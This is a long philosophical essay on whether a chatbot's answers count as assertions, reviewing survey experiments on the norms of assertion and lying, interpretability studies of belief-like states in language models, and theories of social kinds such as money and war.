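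Surveying more people would help only if we knew how often users say "asserts" when a chatbot has the states and when it lacks them. Suppose we knew that these rates were exactly 90% and 85%. If 1,000 users judged the same chatbot, we would expect about 900 to say "asserts" if it had the states and about 850 if it didn't, and we could easily tell these results apart. But to learn the rates, we would need to test users on chatbots that we already knew to have the states and on others that we knew to lack them, and philosophers don't agree on a single example of the first kind. Changing the wording of the question could also shift the result by five points, which is as large as the difference between the two rates.

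The calculation also assumes that users make mistakes independently. But they all respond to the same fluent text, so if it misleads one of them, it will probably mislead most of the others. In that case, 1,000 answers may be little better evidence than one.

Connolly reports a test that gives some idea of how well people can judge from text alone. Anna Strasser, Eric Schwitzgebel and David Schwitzgebel trained a version of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Participants saw five answers to a question and had to pick the one Dennett had written. Ordinary participants did about as well as guessing, which would be right 20% of the time. Readers of a philosophy blog were right 48% of the time, and experts on Dennett 51%.

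If GPT-3 had no beliefs about these questions, ordinary participants couldn't distinguish text that came from somebody's beliefs from text that didn't. But they were looking for the views of one man, which most of them hardly knew, and nobody had asked them to look for signs of belief. Chatbot users, unlike these participants, also know that a program wrote each answer they read. This doesn't help them much here, because they would know it whether or not the chatbot had the states. Kneer's participants didn't face this difficulty, because he told them in the story what the robot thought.

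### Looking inside the model

Researchers can examine a language model more directly than users can. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers can record and change. They can also train a simple program, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the sentence the model is processing is true.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace how philosophers and engineers have argued over the results. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell and, with a different method, Burns and colleagues presented evidence that probes could detect whether sentences were true. Azaria and Mitchell described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that the probes did not carry over well to new kinds of sentences.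 They also argued that a state is a belief only if the system uses it to produce behaviour that fits its content. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but the tree doesn't use that information to guide its behaviour, so by this standard the rings are not a belief.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark addressed both points in 2024 by assembling better sets of sentences and intervening on the activations. In two models from Meta's LLaMA family, they found a direction in the activations that tracked whether a sentence was true. When they shifted the activations along it, the models treated false statements as true, or true ones as false. This is much better evidence of something like belief than a successful probe, because it shows that the state affects what the model does.

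Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a drug is safe with alcohol, and it wrongly answers "Yes". Researchers could check whether the chatbot's internal state represents "the drug is safe with alcohol" as true or false while it produces that answer. If the state represents the claim as false, the answer looks more like a lie than a mistake. Researchers could then change the state and see whether the answer changes too.

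Researchers could still dispute what the state represents. It might track what is true, what most people say, or what a textbook would say, and these coincide for most of the sentences researchers use. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has argued that at least one common method can't distinguish the content researchers have in mind from rival candidates. Sentences about popular misconceptions would make a better test, because what is true differs from what people say.

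A speaker can also represent a claim without believing it. Williams and colleagues point out that believing a house is on fire is quite different from intending to set it on fire, though both involve the same proposition. They think the question of whether models have anything corresponding to this difference is important but under-investigated. In 2025 Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for a belief-like state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. They think a state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. According to Williams and colleagues, it remains highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs and intentions in the sense that lying requires.

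There is less evidence about intentions. Williams and Bayne cite a 2023 study in which Todd and colleagues found compact internal states that represented tasks, such as translating into Spanish or finding a word's opposite. By changing these states, the researchers could make a model start or stop a task. Such a state guides what the model does, as an intention would. But a state that makes a model translate is very different from an intention that somebody believe something because they recognise that intention.

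Researchers can also compare a chatbot's answer with what it treats as true in other conversations, without examining the model's internals. After it answers "Yes", they could ask it in separate conversations to plan a dinner for someone who takes the drug, correct a leaflet that recommends wine with the drug, and advise a nervous host. If the chatbot leaves wine off every menu and removes the recommendation from the leaflet, its "Yes" doesn't match what it treats as true elsewhere.

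Consistent answers would suggest a stable state behind them, but they could also come from consistent texts in the training data. Combining the two methods would be more convincing. If changing a single internal state altered the answer, the menu and the leaflet together, that state would do much of what a belief does.

### "But I don't believe that"

Some accounts also require a speaker to understand what asserting involves, and a new study bears on this. In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues report what they describe as the first test of Moore's paradox in language models. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves may be true. The usual explanation is that the speaker, by asserting that it is raining, represents herself as believing it, and then denies that she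 does.

The researchers tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven downloadable models from three families. The models read that a woman called Robin had sincerely said something like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and judged whether this made sense. Like people, they mostly rated such sentences worse than ordinary ones but better than flat contradictions such as "The side gate is closed, but it isn't".

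In another version, a teacher has asked Robin to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment of her own. "But I don't believe that" makes sense as a comment there. The models' acceptance of the sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering, and by 40 when they didn't. For an ordinary sentence, the same change of setting changed acceptance by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. So most models' judgements depended on whether Robin was asserting or reading aloud.

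Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reached these judgements by reasoning about Robin's state of mind. They asked each model what Robin would say in each of 12 situations. Separately, they asked which of these situations she might be in if she said the paradoxical sentence. A listener who relied on their own idea of how people speak would give matching answers to the two questions. The answers matched in every situation for only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning mode.

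In one scenario, Robin has good engineering evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Many models ruled out her saying "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is". Yet when asked to interpret that sentence, they accepted that she might be in this situation. Such mistakes became more common when the models reasoned first. Claude Haiku and the Qwen models also mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models seem to have learned Moore's paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers.

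This is evidence that the tested models don't fully grasp what assertion requires of a speaker. It doesn't show whether they believe what they output, since all the questions were about Robin. Small children would probably do badly on such a test even though they have beliefs, and a program might pass it without having any. Zheng and colleagues also warn that larger commercial models may behave differently, and that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

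Chatbots sometimes say things close to Moore's sentence. Connolly gives examples from 2023 in which chatbots asked for a preference or an opinion reminded users that they were only an AI. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Yes, the drug is safe with alcohol. As an AI, I have no beliefs." If the "Yes" is an assertion, and assertion works as Moore thought, this should sound as absurd as Robin's remark about the gate. Users who see nothing odd in it may not hear the "Yes" as an assertion, or they may ignore the disclaimer.

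### Are the requirements too human?

Cappelen and Dever would say that all this asks too much of chatbots. According to Williams and Bayne, Cappelen and Dever suspect that current theories of assertion are "parochial" and "too anthropocentric", because philosophers built them around accidental features of human communication. They therefore hope for a more abstract notion that also fits machines. On a similar reply that Connolly describes, chatbots do something that *functions* like believing, and it is unhelpful to insist on exactly the capacities humans have.

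Almotahari considers a version that doesn't require redefining belief or assertion. Someone could concede that language models don't believe or intend anything, call their outputs "quasi-assertions", and claim that these pass on information in basically the same way as human assertions. On this view, the user's knowledge depends on whether a reliable information state caused the "Yes", and it might not matter whether that state counts as a belief.

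Almotahari replies that people pass on knowledge by assertion in a spirit of "discursive respect". A speaker with this respect considers what her partner wants from the conversation and acts accordingly. In a joint project, respect calls for respect in return, and someone who doesn't return it is "mooching". Almotahari argues that we don't owe present-day language models this respect, and infers that they don't have it for us. This is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks that chatbots do take users' aims into account, because that person could equally conclude that we do owe them respect. Respect is also one more state that users can't see, since a chatbot may sound helpful with or without it.

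A stronger reason to keep some belief requirement is that we need it to tell lies from mistakes. A pharmacist who wrongly believes a drug is safe and one who knows it isn't may both call it safe, but they differ in what they believe. Williams and colleagues discuss proposals to count an AI system as deceptive whenever it keeps misleading users in predictable ways, regardless of its internal states. They point out that anyone hoping to detect lies from those states needs a richer notion of deception, in which the states matter.

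So belief, unlike vocal cords, isn't an accidental feature of human speech. But a speaker may not need beliefs exactly like ours. A state that plays the role of belief, like the kind Marks and Tegmark were looking for, might be enough. Cappelen and Dever could then be right that Grice's nested intentions are too human a standard, but wrong if they wanted to drop inner states altogether. Williams and Bayne aren't convinced that existing theories are too human-centred, and they doubt that the best theory will count current chatbots as full asserters.

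### Asserting by degrees

Williams and Bayne think there is a good case on both sides. They support the case for chatbot assertion by pointing out that some outputs function to inform, that chatbots readily defend or retract them, and that chatbots seem to switch between asserting, asking, warning, quoting and pretending. On the other side, they note that chatbots may lack understanding, beliefs and intentions, a grasp of other minds, and the right relation to the norms of assertion. But they think these objections mostly show that chatbots have the required features *in part*.

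A chatbot that has never tasted wine may still partly understand the word "wine", as a blind person can partly understand "red". Concepts such as addition may not depend on the senses at all, and many chatbots now process images and sound as well as text. Williams and Bayne cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found language models' reasoning about what people think to be brittle at best, but they suggest that a simpler sensitivity to what the audience knows and needs might be enough for a lesser kind of assertion. They also think chatbots are partly open to correction, even if, as Butlin and Viebahn argue, chatbots have no interests at stake.

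Williams and Bayne call this lesser kind proto-assertion and compare it to a child's first hesitant steps. A toddler who points at a picture and says "dino!" may have a very confused idea of dinosaurs, but she is doing more than making a noise. They don't claim that chatbots are just like toddlers. Chatbots may grasp many concepts better and follow the norms of assertion more closely, though toddlers are plausibly closer to asserting overall.

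Green and Michel doubt that anything can be a speech act "in part, or to some degree". They say that promising and betting aren't matters of quantity. Williams and Bayne answer that children acquire the relevant abilities gradually, so there need not be a sharp line between those who can assert and those who can't. But an ability can develop gradually even if each use of it is all or nothing. A child takes months to learn chess, for example, but on any given move she either castles or doesn't.

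Some conditions may also be essential. A couple who exchange rings in front of guests without consenting to marry aren't partly married. Likewise, if assertion requires intending to inform someone, a chatbot that lacks this intention doesn't partly assert anything, even if it meets every other condition.

Williams and Bayne return to the thermometer that recalibrates itself to show that features add up. They agree that it seems a poor candidate even for proto-assertion, but they think we would feel less sure if it could also defend its readings, switch between kinds of speech and form abstract belief-like states. That may well be true, but some of these additions are behaviours that would mislead us if the important states were missing, so our growing doubt is only weak evidence that the thermometer is getting closer to asserting.

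If Williams and Bayne are right, a yes/no survey is a poor instrument. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 participants say the chatbot asserted that the drug was safe, and 400 say it didn't. Perhaps nearly everyone thinks it came fairly close to asserting, and 600 of them counted that as asserting. Or perhaps 600 regard it as a speaker like the pharmacist and 400 as a device like a thermometer. The survey would give the same result in both cases. The 60% also wouldn't mean that the chatbot is 60% of the way to asserting.

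Even the correct answer to the survey would be misleading. Williams and Bayne distinguish proto-assertion from assertion proper, roughly as toddling differs from walking. Strictly speaking, participants who agree with them should answer "no" when asked whether chatbots make assertions, and the researchers would count them together with people who think a chatbot no more makes assertions than a thermometer does.

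Researchers could learn more by asking participants to compare the chatbot's "Yes" with a thermometer reading, a toddler's "dino!" and a pharmacist's "Yes". They could also ask separately to what extent the chatbot understood the question, meant to inform the user, and could have said something it took to be false. The answers would show whether people already have an in-between category for chatbots, and which features they base it on. But participants would still be guessing to what extent the chatbot has those features, because rating its understanding from 0 to 10 instead of ticking "yes" or "no" doesn't let them see any more of the model's inner workings.

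## Can surveys show which theory of assertion is right?

People can't see whether a chatbot has beliefs, intentions or interests, so if assertion requires any of these, people's opinions are poor evidence of whether its "Yes" is an assertion. But their opinions might help to show whether assertion has such a requirement. Many philosophers think that a theory of assertion should capture a concept that ordinary speakers share. If they are right, we could use surveys to find out which theory to apply to the "Yes", even if users' opinions don't make it an assertion.

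To test theories of assertion with surveys, researchers look for cases where the theories conflict, ask people about those cases and prefer the theory that best fits the answers. Philosophers call this the method of cases, though traditionally they have consulted only themselves and their colleagues. The table shows what three simplified theories imply about three cases. According to the audience theory, an utterance is an assertion if and only if its audience takes it as one. The intention theory requires a speaker who means to be believed, in Grice's sense. The sanction theory, like Butlin and Viebahn's, requires a speaker for whom losing credibility would be bad.

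| Case | Audience theory | Intention theory | Sanction theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A household that knows all about its parrot takes the bird's "It's raining" as a statement | Assertion | Not an assertion | Not an assertion |
| An actor on stage sees a real fire and shouts "The theatre is on fire!", but the audience thinks it's part of the play | Not an assertion | Assertion | Assertion |
| A robot with beliefs and intentions, but nothing to lose, tells a guest that the manager is out, and the guest takes its word for it | Assertion | Assertion | Not an assertion |

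A good reason to leave chatbots out of the cases is that participants disagree about what chatbots are like, so their answers would reflect both their concept of assertion and their beliefs about software. The cases in the table avoid this problem because the story supplies the facts. If most participants sided with the intention theory, researchers would still need other methods to find out whether chatbots have the intentions the theory requires.

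Nobody appears to have run this experiment. But since 2013 philosophers have used the same method to find out when a human speaker may assert something, and their results show how well it works.

### Maria's watch

The main dispute is over whether we may assert only what we know, as Williamson thinks, or whether a justified belief is enough. The two rules differ when a speaker has good evidence for a false claim. She is justified in believing it, but she can't know it because it is false.

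In *The test of truth* (2013), John Turri put such a case to ordinary people. Maria owns so many watches that she keeps an inventory, which she knows is extremely accurate but not perfect. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner. The inventory lists one, but in one version of the story it is wrong. Nearly everyone thought Maria should say she had the watch when the inventory was right, but most thought she shouldn't when it was wrong, although her evidence was the same in both versions.

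In Turri's *The Distinctive “Should” of Assertability*, 200 participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Maria should make a particular claim. The average rating was 6.4 when the claim was true and 3.0 when it was false. Ratings did not differ significantly between cases where a curious neighbour asked her and cases where a federal prosecutor did.

These results count against the justified-belief rule, but they don't favour the knowledge rule over a truth rule, because Maria's false claim would break both. Turri tested the knowledge rule more directly in *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion* (2015). As Kneer reports in *The norm of assertion* (2018), participants in one of Turri's experiments thought that a man called Mallory should say that avocados contain vitamin K if he knew it, but not if he didn't. But people who don't know something often have no good evidence for it either,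 and in that case the justified-belief rule gives the same result.

Reuter and Brössel, in *No Knowledge Required* (2019), suspected that two details had produced Turri's original result. The remark that the inventory isn't perfect might lead people to think that Maria's evidence wasn't good enough. And it is one thing to say that Maria *should* make the claim, and another to say that she *may*. They gave a little over 200 people one of four versions of the story, with a database in place of the inventory. In all four versions the database was wrong. These are the shares who answered "yes":

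| | Maria knows that the database is fallible | The story doesn't mention this |
|---|---|---|
| Should Maria tell her guest that she has the watch? | 18.5% | 62.5% |
| Was Maria permitted to tell him? | 76.9% | 87.8% |

The version closest to Turri's reproduced his result. But changing the question raised the share by 58 percentage points, and leaving out the remark about fallibility raised it by 44.

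Reuter and Brössel then separated truth from evidence. In one version of a story, Maria says that her watch is in her safe, where she recently saw it, but a burglar has just taken it. Of the participants who read this version, 91% thought she was permitted to say so. In the other version, she has forgotten that she owns the watch and says that it isn't in the safe, which is true only because of the burglar. Of those who read this version, 26% thought she was permitted to say that, and 49% thought she wasn't.

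However, the answer options included reasons. A participant who thought Maria was permitted to speak because she had honestly forgotten could choose only "Yes, because there is no 1990 Rolex Submariner in her safe" or "Other / Don't know". About a quarter of the participants chose "Other / Don't know", so the share who excused her may be higher than 26%.

Kneer reached the same conclusion with other stories. In one, a friend on the phone asks June the time, and she reads it off a station clock, not knowing that the clock stopped weeks ago. Most participants (85%) judged it appropriate or permissible for her to say that it was half past five, although almost none of them thought this was true. Belief alone was not enough, however. In another story, Carlos tells a woman at an airport which gate her flight leaves from, based only on a hunch. Most participants accepted that he believed what he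 said, but only 16% approved of his saying it.

In 2021 Kneer compared three countries, with 1,091 participants. In the first of his two stories, Bob has good reason to think that a colleague drives an American car, but she has recently switched to a German one. The other was the airport story. These are the shares who thought that the speaker should make the claim or that it was appropriate:

| | United States | Germany | Japan |
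|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's false claim, based on good evidence | 80% | 75% | 83% |
| Carlos's claim, based on the departure list | 96% | 99% | 96% |
| Carlos's claim, based on a hunch | 12% | 7% | 2% |

*Should I say that?* (Marsili and Wiegmann, 2021) tries to explain why Turri's results were so different. "Should" can express a duty or what would serve a person's aims. In the second sense, a man who has lost his keys should look under the sofa if they are there, though he breaks no rule by looking somewhere else first. Maria wants to give her guest a correct answer, so in this sense she shouldn't say she has a watch when she doesn't, even if nobody could object to her saying it.

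Marsili and Wiegmann repeated Turri's experiment and asked participants what they had meant when they said that Maria shouldn't make the claim. Most had been thinking of her aims. When the researchers reworded the story so that "should" would be read as a matter of duty, for instance by changing its tenses, most participants approved of the false claim.

Turri had tried to rule out explanations of this kind. His participants also rated whether Maria's statement would be false, immoral, irrational, impolite or illegal, and their ratings of falsity best predicted whether they thought she should make it. But he didn't ask whether the statement would achieve what Maria wanted. A false answer wouldn't achieve it, so his results fit Marsili and Wiegmann's explanation just as well as his own.

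The word "should" can't be the whole explanation, though, because Kneer's participants in all three countries were answering a "should" question when they approved of Bob's false claim. Reuter and Brössel's figures suggest that the remark about the fallible inventory might account for some of the remaining difference. But Turri replied in *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* (2020) with a pre-registered experiment in which leaving out such a remark had no effect.

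Defenders of the knowledge rule can also accept the newer figures by arguing that Maria breaks the rule but has a good excuse, and that participants who call her claim permissible are excusing her. Kneer and Marsili, in *The truth about assertion and retraction*, reply that when people excuse someone for breaking a rule, only about half of them also deny that the person broke it, whereas far more than half approve of claims like Maria's. Marsili and Wiegmann also gave participants the option of saying that Maria had broken a rule inadvertently, and almost nobody chose it. On balance the evidence favours justified belief, though Kneer and Marsili have both taken part in the dispute they are reviewing.

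### Asking the same questions about a chatbot

In these studies, between 18.5% and 83% of people said that somebody "should" make a well-supported but false claim, depending on the story and the sample. The results varied this much even though Maria, June and Bob are ordinary people in ordinary situations, and everyone agrees that they make assertions. A chatbot survey that used only one story and one question would therefore deserve little confidence.

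"Should" is even more ambiguous when people apply it to a machine. Saying that a thermometer should show 20 degrees in a 20-degree room means only that it is faulty if it doesn't. Participants who say the chatbot shouldn't have answered "Yes" about the drug might mean that it broke a rule for speakers, that it malfunctioned, or that the answer was dangerous. Researchers could copy Marsili and Wiegmann's follow-up question and ask participants which of these they meant. They could do the same with "told".

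Participants may also refuse to imagine part of a story. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey described a paediatrician, Sebastian, who has studied vaccines for years and knows that the evidence shows no link with autism. His daughter's autism diagnosis has shaken his convictions, but he still tells a patient's parents that there is no link. Lackey thinks Sebastian should say this even though he doesn't believe it. If she is right, the case is a counterexample to the knowledge rule.

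In *Selfless Assertions*, Turri gave the story to 99 people but left out Lackey's statement that Sebastian neither believes nor knows what he says. Most of them (84%) agreed, as Lackey does, that Sebastian should tell the parents there is no link, but 89% also agreed that he believed or knew this "at least on some level". Turri dropped that phrase from the question in a second experiment, and 73% still agreed.

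The same could happen with the robot that has nothing to lose. Participants might assume, without saying so, that it would be sorry if the hotel switched it off, and call its answer an assertion for that reason. Researchers would have to ask participants whether they thought anything was at stake for the robot. Otherwise, a defender of the sanction theory could explain away any result, much as defenders of the knowledge rule do by appealing to excuses.

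Even if the experiments on Maria had produced complete agreement, they would only show when an assertion is acceptable. The cases in the first table are more useful here because they concern what *counts* as an assertion, but researchers have much less experience with them.

### From "it lied" to "it asserted"

Researchers could ask about lying instead of using the awkward word "assert", as Kneer did with his hotel robot. This would work if all lies were assertions, as most philosophers hold. Andreas Stokke agrees that they are, and he also thinks that nobody can assert something merely by presupposing it. He concludes that a question can mislead but can't be a lie.

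Viebahn and colleagues found that most people disagree. In one of their stories, Anna wants her classmate Billy to believe that there is a maths exam the next day, although there isn't. She texts him, "Have you revised for the maths exam tomorrow?" Across eight stories of this kind, between 72% and 97% of participants said the speaker had lied.

The participants didn't call every deception a lie. In another story, a therapist knows that a woman's son has just died, but tells her truthfully that he was happy and healthy the day before. Between 40% and 50% called this a lie, depending on whether they could also say that the therapist had misled or deceived her. When a man packs his bags and leaves in a taxi to make a neighbour think he is going on a journey, between 30% and 46% called it a lie. The ordinary concept of lying therefore seems narrower than that of deception but wider than that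 of insincere assertion.

Anyone who still wants to infer "it asserted" from "it lied" has to say either that Anna asserted that there was an exam by asking her question, or that most participants misused the word "lie". The alternative is to give up the view that all lies are assertions. Viebahn has proposed that a liar need only *commit* herself to something she believes to be false, and Anna arguably does this. We can't use data about lying to choose between these options without already having a theory of assertion, which is what the data were supposed to help us choose.

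Researchers could still test whether people call a chatbot's false "Yes" a lie more readily than the question "Did you know that this drug is safe with alcohol?" Viebahn and colleagues made a similar comparison with human speakers. Participants rated how far they agreed that Anna had lied on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.9 when she wrote "There will be a maths exam tomorrow" and 6.1 when she asked a question that presupposed this. A similar gap for a chatbot would suggest that people distinguish what it states from what it presupposes. But both scores are close to the top of the scale, so such a gap would be hard to measure precisely.

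### Is there an ordinary concept to find?

Surveys can reveal the ordinary concept of assertion only if people have one. In *Against Assertion* (2011), Herman Cappelen argued that assertion is largely an invention of philosophers. People say things, and different rules and responsibilities apply to what they say in different situations. He thinks we can explain this without supposing that there is one act, assertion, with its own defining rule.

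People don't use the verb "assert" as philosophers do, which gives Cappelen some support. "She asserted her innocence" suggests that she insisted on it, perhaps against opposition, but a pharmacist who answers a customer's question simply tells him something. A participant who says the chatbot didn't "assert" that the drug was safe may mean only that it wasn't very forceful.

Philosophers can reply that they explain their technical term with ordinary verbs such as "state", "claim" and "tell". Researchers could test several of these verbs in the same survey. If people applied them all to the same utterances, that would suggest a single concept lies behind them. If most people agreed that the chatbot "said" the drug was safe, but not that it "claimed" or "told" the user that it was, Cappelen's view would look better. So his objection is partly empirical, and a survey could help test it.

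Even if people share a concept of assertion, it may not have a precise definition. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and they may likewise consider some utterances better examples of assertion than others. Marsili acknowledges that searching for necessary and sufficient conditions has known limits, but he thinks it still helps us understand assertion. If people judge new cases by their resemblance to typical ones, even the theory that best fits their answers may fail to predict many of those answers.

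Almotahari compares assertion to gold. Unlike Cappelen, he assumes that "assertion" names a real kind of speech act. If he is right, surveys can't reveal what assertion is, just as an opinion poll couldn't have revealed that gold is an element.

But chemists had to start with samples that people already called gold. Ordinary judgements could similarly pick out clear examples of assertion, and philosophers could then ask what these have in common. The trouble is that clear examples share too many features to show which ones make them assertions. When a pharmacist gives a customer a correct answer, she believes it, means to inform him and has a reputation to lose, and he understands what she is doing. This is an assertion on every theory. Philosophers can't remove the pharmacist's interests to see whether she still asserts anything, the way a chemist can separate gold from the other metals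 in an alloy. They can only imagine a speaker without those interests, and then they have to rely on somebody's judgement about an imaginary case.

### Whose judgement, and how considered?

Antti Kauppinen argued in *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy* (2007) that surveys collect the wrong kind of judgement. He thinks that when philosophers claim "we" would call something an assertion, they mean that competent speakers would do so after thinking about the case under good conditions and considering only what the word means. Turri's participants spent about two minutes on the task and earned 40 cents. Kauppinen would rather have philosophers talk with people, as Socrates did, and help them notice ambiguities and correct mistakes.

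Marsili and Wiegmann's follow-up question changed how we should read Turri's results. Researchers could go further and interview people at length. But an interviewer who keeps asking "Are you sure?" until the answers make sense to him may end up recording his own concept of assertion.

Considered answers are also not obviously better evidence. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), Edouard Machery takes a concept to consist of the information that comes to mind by default when someone thinks about something. On this view, quick answers may be what a researcher needs. Suppose a user first says that the chatbot told him the drug was safe, and after some thought says that it only produced text. For Machery, the first answer may be the better guide to the user's concept of telling. For Kauppinen, the second probably is, unless the user has merely changed his mind about how chatbots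 work.

Another objection is that philosophers don't need intuitions. Cappelen, in *Philosophy without Intuitions* (2012), and Max Deutsch, in *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015), hold that philosophers support their verdicts about cases with arguments. If so, a survey can't refute those verdicts, just as it can't refute a historian's claim backed by documents. Much of the debate about chatbots does rely on arguments. Butlin and Viebahn give reasons for thinking that assertion requires openness to sanctions, and Williams and Bayne answer them without appealing to surveys.

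But Butlin and Viebahn's condition about interests also depends on a verdict about a case, namely that the thermometer with a feedback button asserts nothing. Someone who thinks it does assert something doesn't need the condition. Butlin and Viebahn could argue for their verdict, but they would need premises about what asserting involves, and they would eventually reach one that they accept simply because it seems right. At that point, it matters whether the premise also seems right to other people.

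Perhaps a theory of assertion only needs to seem right to experts. Philosophers have spent years thinking about difficult cases, and we trust a radiologist's reading of an X-ray over a passer-by's. But philosophers hardly ever find out whether they were right, as radiologists often do, so it is unclear how practice would have improved their judgement.

In a 2015 study of moral dilemmas, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of the cases influenced professional philosophers as much as they influenced other academics. Philosophers who claimed expertise on those dilemmas were no less influenced. Making participants wait and think about other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effects either, which is also a problem for Kauppinen's reliance on reflection.

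Schwitzgebel and Cushman didn't test judgements about assertion, but experts disagree about cases like Maria's. According to Reuter and Brössel, Igor Douven, who defends the justified-belief rule, sees nothing improper in a reasonable assertion that happens to be false, whereas Williamson thinks it violates the norm. Each man's verdict supports his own theory. Philosophical training is still useful for other parts of the work. For example, philosophers noticed that "should" was ambiguous and designed experiments to find out how participants understood it.

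Viebahn and colleagues defend using ordinary judgements about lying on the grounds that people tell and encounter lies every day. They add that philosophers who discuss the ethics of lying want to know about lying as people ordinarily understand it, not a technical substitute. Both points apply to telling people things, which is even more common than lying. They are less convincing for a parrot that states the weather or a robot that has beliefs but nothing to lose, because people have no experience of either.

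This is close to Machery's position. He reviews evidence that people's verdicts on unusual cases vary with their background and with how the researcher presents the case, and he concludes that we can't learn from such verdicts what knowledge or responsibility must be. But he thinks the concepts people actually have are worth studying, and that experiments are a good way to study them. If he is right, surveys can show what concept of assertion people have, but not whether an assertion must, for example, have an intention behind it.

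### Changing the concept

Even if surveys established that assertion, as most people understand it, requires beliefs, we could still decide to use the word differently. In 2006 astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, although a survey would have shown that almost everyone counted it as one. Cappelen and Dever hope for a more abstract notion of assertion that also fits machines, and they may be proposing a change of this kind rather than describing what people already mean.

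Reuter and Brössel similarly distinguish the norms of assertion a society has from those it *should* have. They suggest that which norms it should have depends partly on its epistemic goals, such as spreading reliable information.

For chatbots, such goals may conflict. Someone who wants companies to answer for false outputs might prefer a wide concept, on which the "Yes" about the drug is an assertion and the user can demand that somebody take it back, while someone who wants users to check what they read might prefer a narrow one, which reserves "telling" for speakers who can answer for what they say. The philosopher Sally Haslanger has argued that we should approach concepts such as gender and race by asking what we want them for.

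P. F. Strawson objected that replacing ordinary concepts with more useful ones changes the subject. A user who wonders whether the chatbot really told him that the drug was safe is using the concept he already has. If philosophers answer "yes" in a new sense of "told", they haven't answered his question. The objection is weaker if it is unclear whether the ordinary concept applies to chatbots, which may well be so, since people developed it when only humans could hold a conversation.

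Surveys could show how far a proposed concept departs from what people now mean, and therefore how much confusion it might cause. Experiments could show what difference adopting the concept would make. For instance, researchers could label a chatbot's answers "The assistant says" for half the participants and "Generated text" for the other half, then count how many in each group check the answer about the drug with a pharmacist. Perhaps the second label would make users more careful but also less likely to complain when an answer turned out to be false. We would then have to decide which effect matters more, which isn't a question about what people mean by "assertion".

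## Can a whole community be wrong about its own practice?

For centuries, most people wrongly classed whales as fish. A society that uses cowry shells as money can't be wrong in the same way, because the shells are money only as long as its members accept them as money. Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, uses this contrast to argue that communities have a special authority over some of the things they create. If assertion is one of those things, people's concept of assertion helps to determine what an assertion is, and it would be hard to see how a whole community of users could be wrong to take a chatbot's "Yes" as an assertion.

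### From money to assertion

Thomasson starts from John Searle's account of money in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). A screwdriver turns screws because of its shape, but people can buy lunch with a dollar bill only because they collectively accept a rule of the form "X counts as Y in context C". Here the rule is that bills issued by the Bureau of Engraving and Printing count as money in the United States. People needn't have an opinion about every bill. One that falls from the press into a crack in the floor is still money even if nobody ever sees it.

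In Thomasson's more general version, something belongs to an institutional kind, such as money, if and only if it meets conditions that the community accepts as sufficient for belonging to that kind. So if Americans accept that whatever the Bureau issues is money, then it is. No economist could discover that Americans had been wrong about this, because their acceptance sets the condition rather than describing one that already existed.

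Here is how the argument might go for the chatbot's answer about the drug:

1. An utterance is an assertion if and only if the community accepts certain conditions as sufficient for being an assertion and the utterance meets them.
2. The community accepts that a plain answer to a serious question is an assertion.
3. So any plain answer to a serious question is an assertion.
4. The chatbot's "Yes" is a plain answer to a serious question.
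5. So the chatbot's "Yes" is an assertion.

This is probably the best argument that users can't all be mistaken. It also gives surveys the clear purpose of finding out which conditions people accept.

Thomasson herself points out that this protection from error has limits. It covers only conditions that people accept as *sufficient*, so nearly everyone could believe that only humans can assert things and still be wrong. The argument could therefore help to show that chatbots assert, but not that they don't. The protection also applies to the community as a whole, not to each member or to outsiders, so an anthropologist can completely misunderstand another society's money.

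Even a large part of the community can be wrong. In 2018 the British Social Attitudes survey found that nearly half of people in England and Wales believed that couples who live together have a "common-law marriage", a status the law there does not recognise. Raimo Tuomela, who like Searle explains institutions by collective acceptance, allows for cases like this. He thinks a small group of "operative members" may set the conditions while everyone else goes along with them. For marriage, these members would include legislators and judges. But nobody holds a comparable office for assertion, so the relevant acceptance would have to come from ordinary speakers.

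### Is assertion like money or like a recession?

Some things depend on people's minds without depending on what people think about those things. Recessions, for example, depend on what people believe and want when they buy, sell and hire, but not on any beliefs about recessions. A country can therefore be in a recession without anybody realising it, or even having the concept. Thomasson accepts that people have no special protection from error about such things.

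In *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, Khalidi (2015) uses this point to divide social kinds into three groups. The last column of the table applies his division to assertion.

| Examples | Does the kind depend on attitudes towards it? | Does each instance depend on attitudes towards it? | If assertion is like this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession, racism | No | No | Everyone could be wrong about what assertion is |
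| Money, war | Yes | No | Everyone could be wrong about the chatbot's "Yes" |
| Permanent resident, prime minister | Yes | Yes | Someone's verdict on the "Yes" would help to make it an assertion |

Assertion probably does not work like permanent residence. If officials grant someone that status because they wrongly think she meets the conditions, she is usually still a permanent resident. But people assert things in diaries that nobody else reads, and no official or hearer has to approve them.

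The case for comparing assertion to money is better, but Khalidi shows that this comparison would still leave room for error. Searle imagined a cocktail party in Paris that gets so out of hand that more people die than at the Battle of Austerlitz. He said it would still be a cocktail party and not a war, because a war has to be thought of as one. Khalidi replies that a bystander or a judge might correctly call it a brawl. Even if everyone agreed it was a cocktail party, they could all be mistaken, because what happens at an event also helps determine what kind of event it is.

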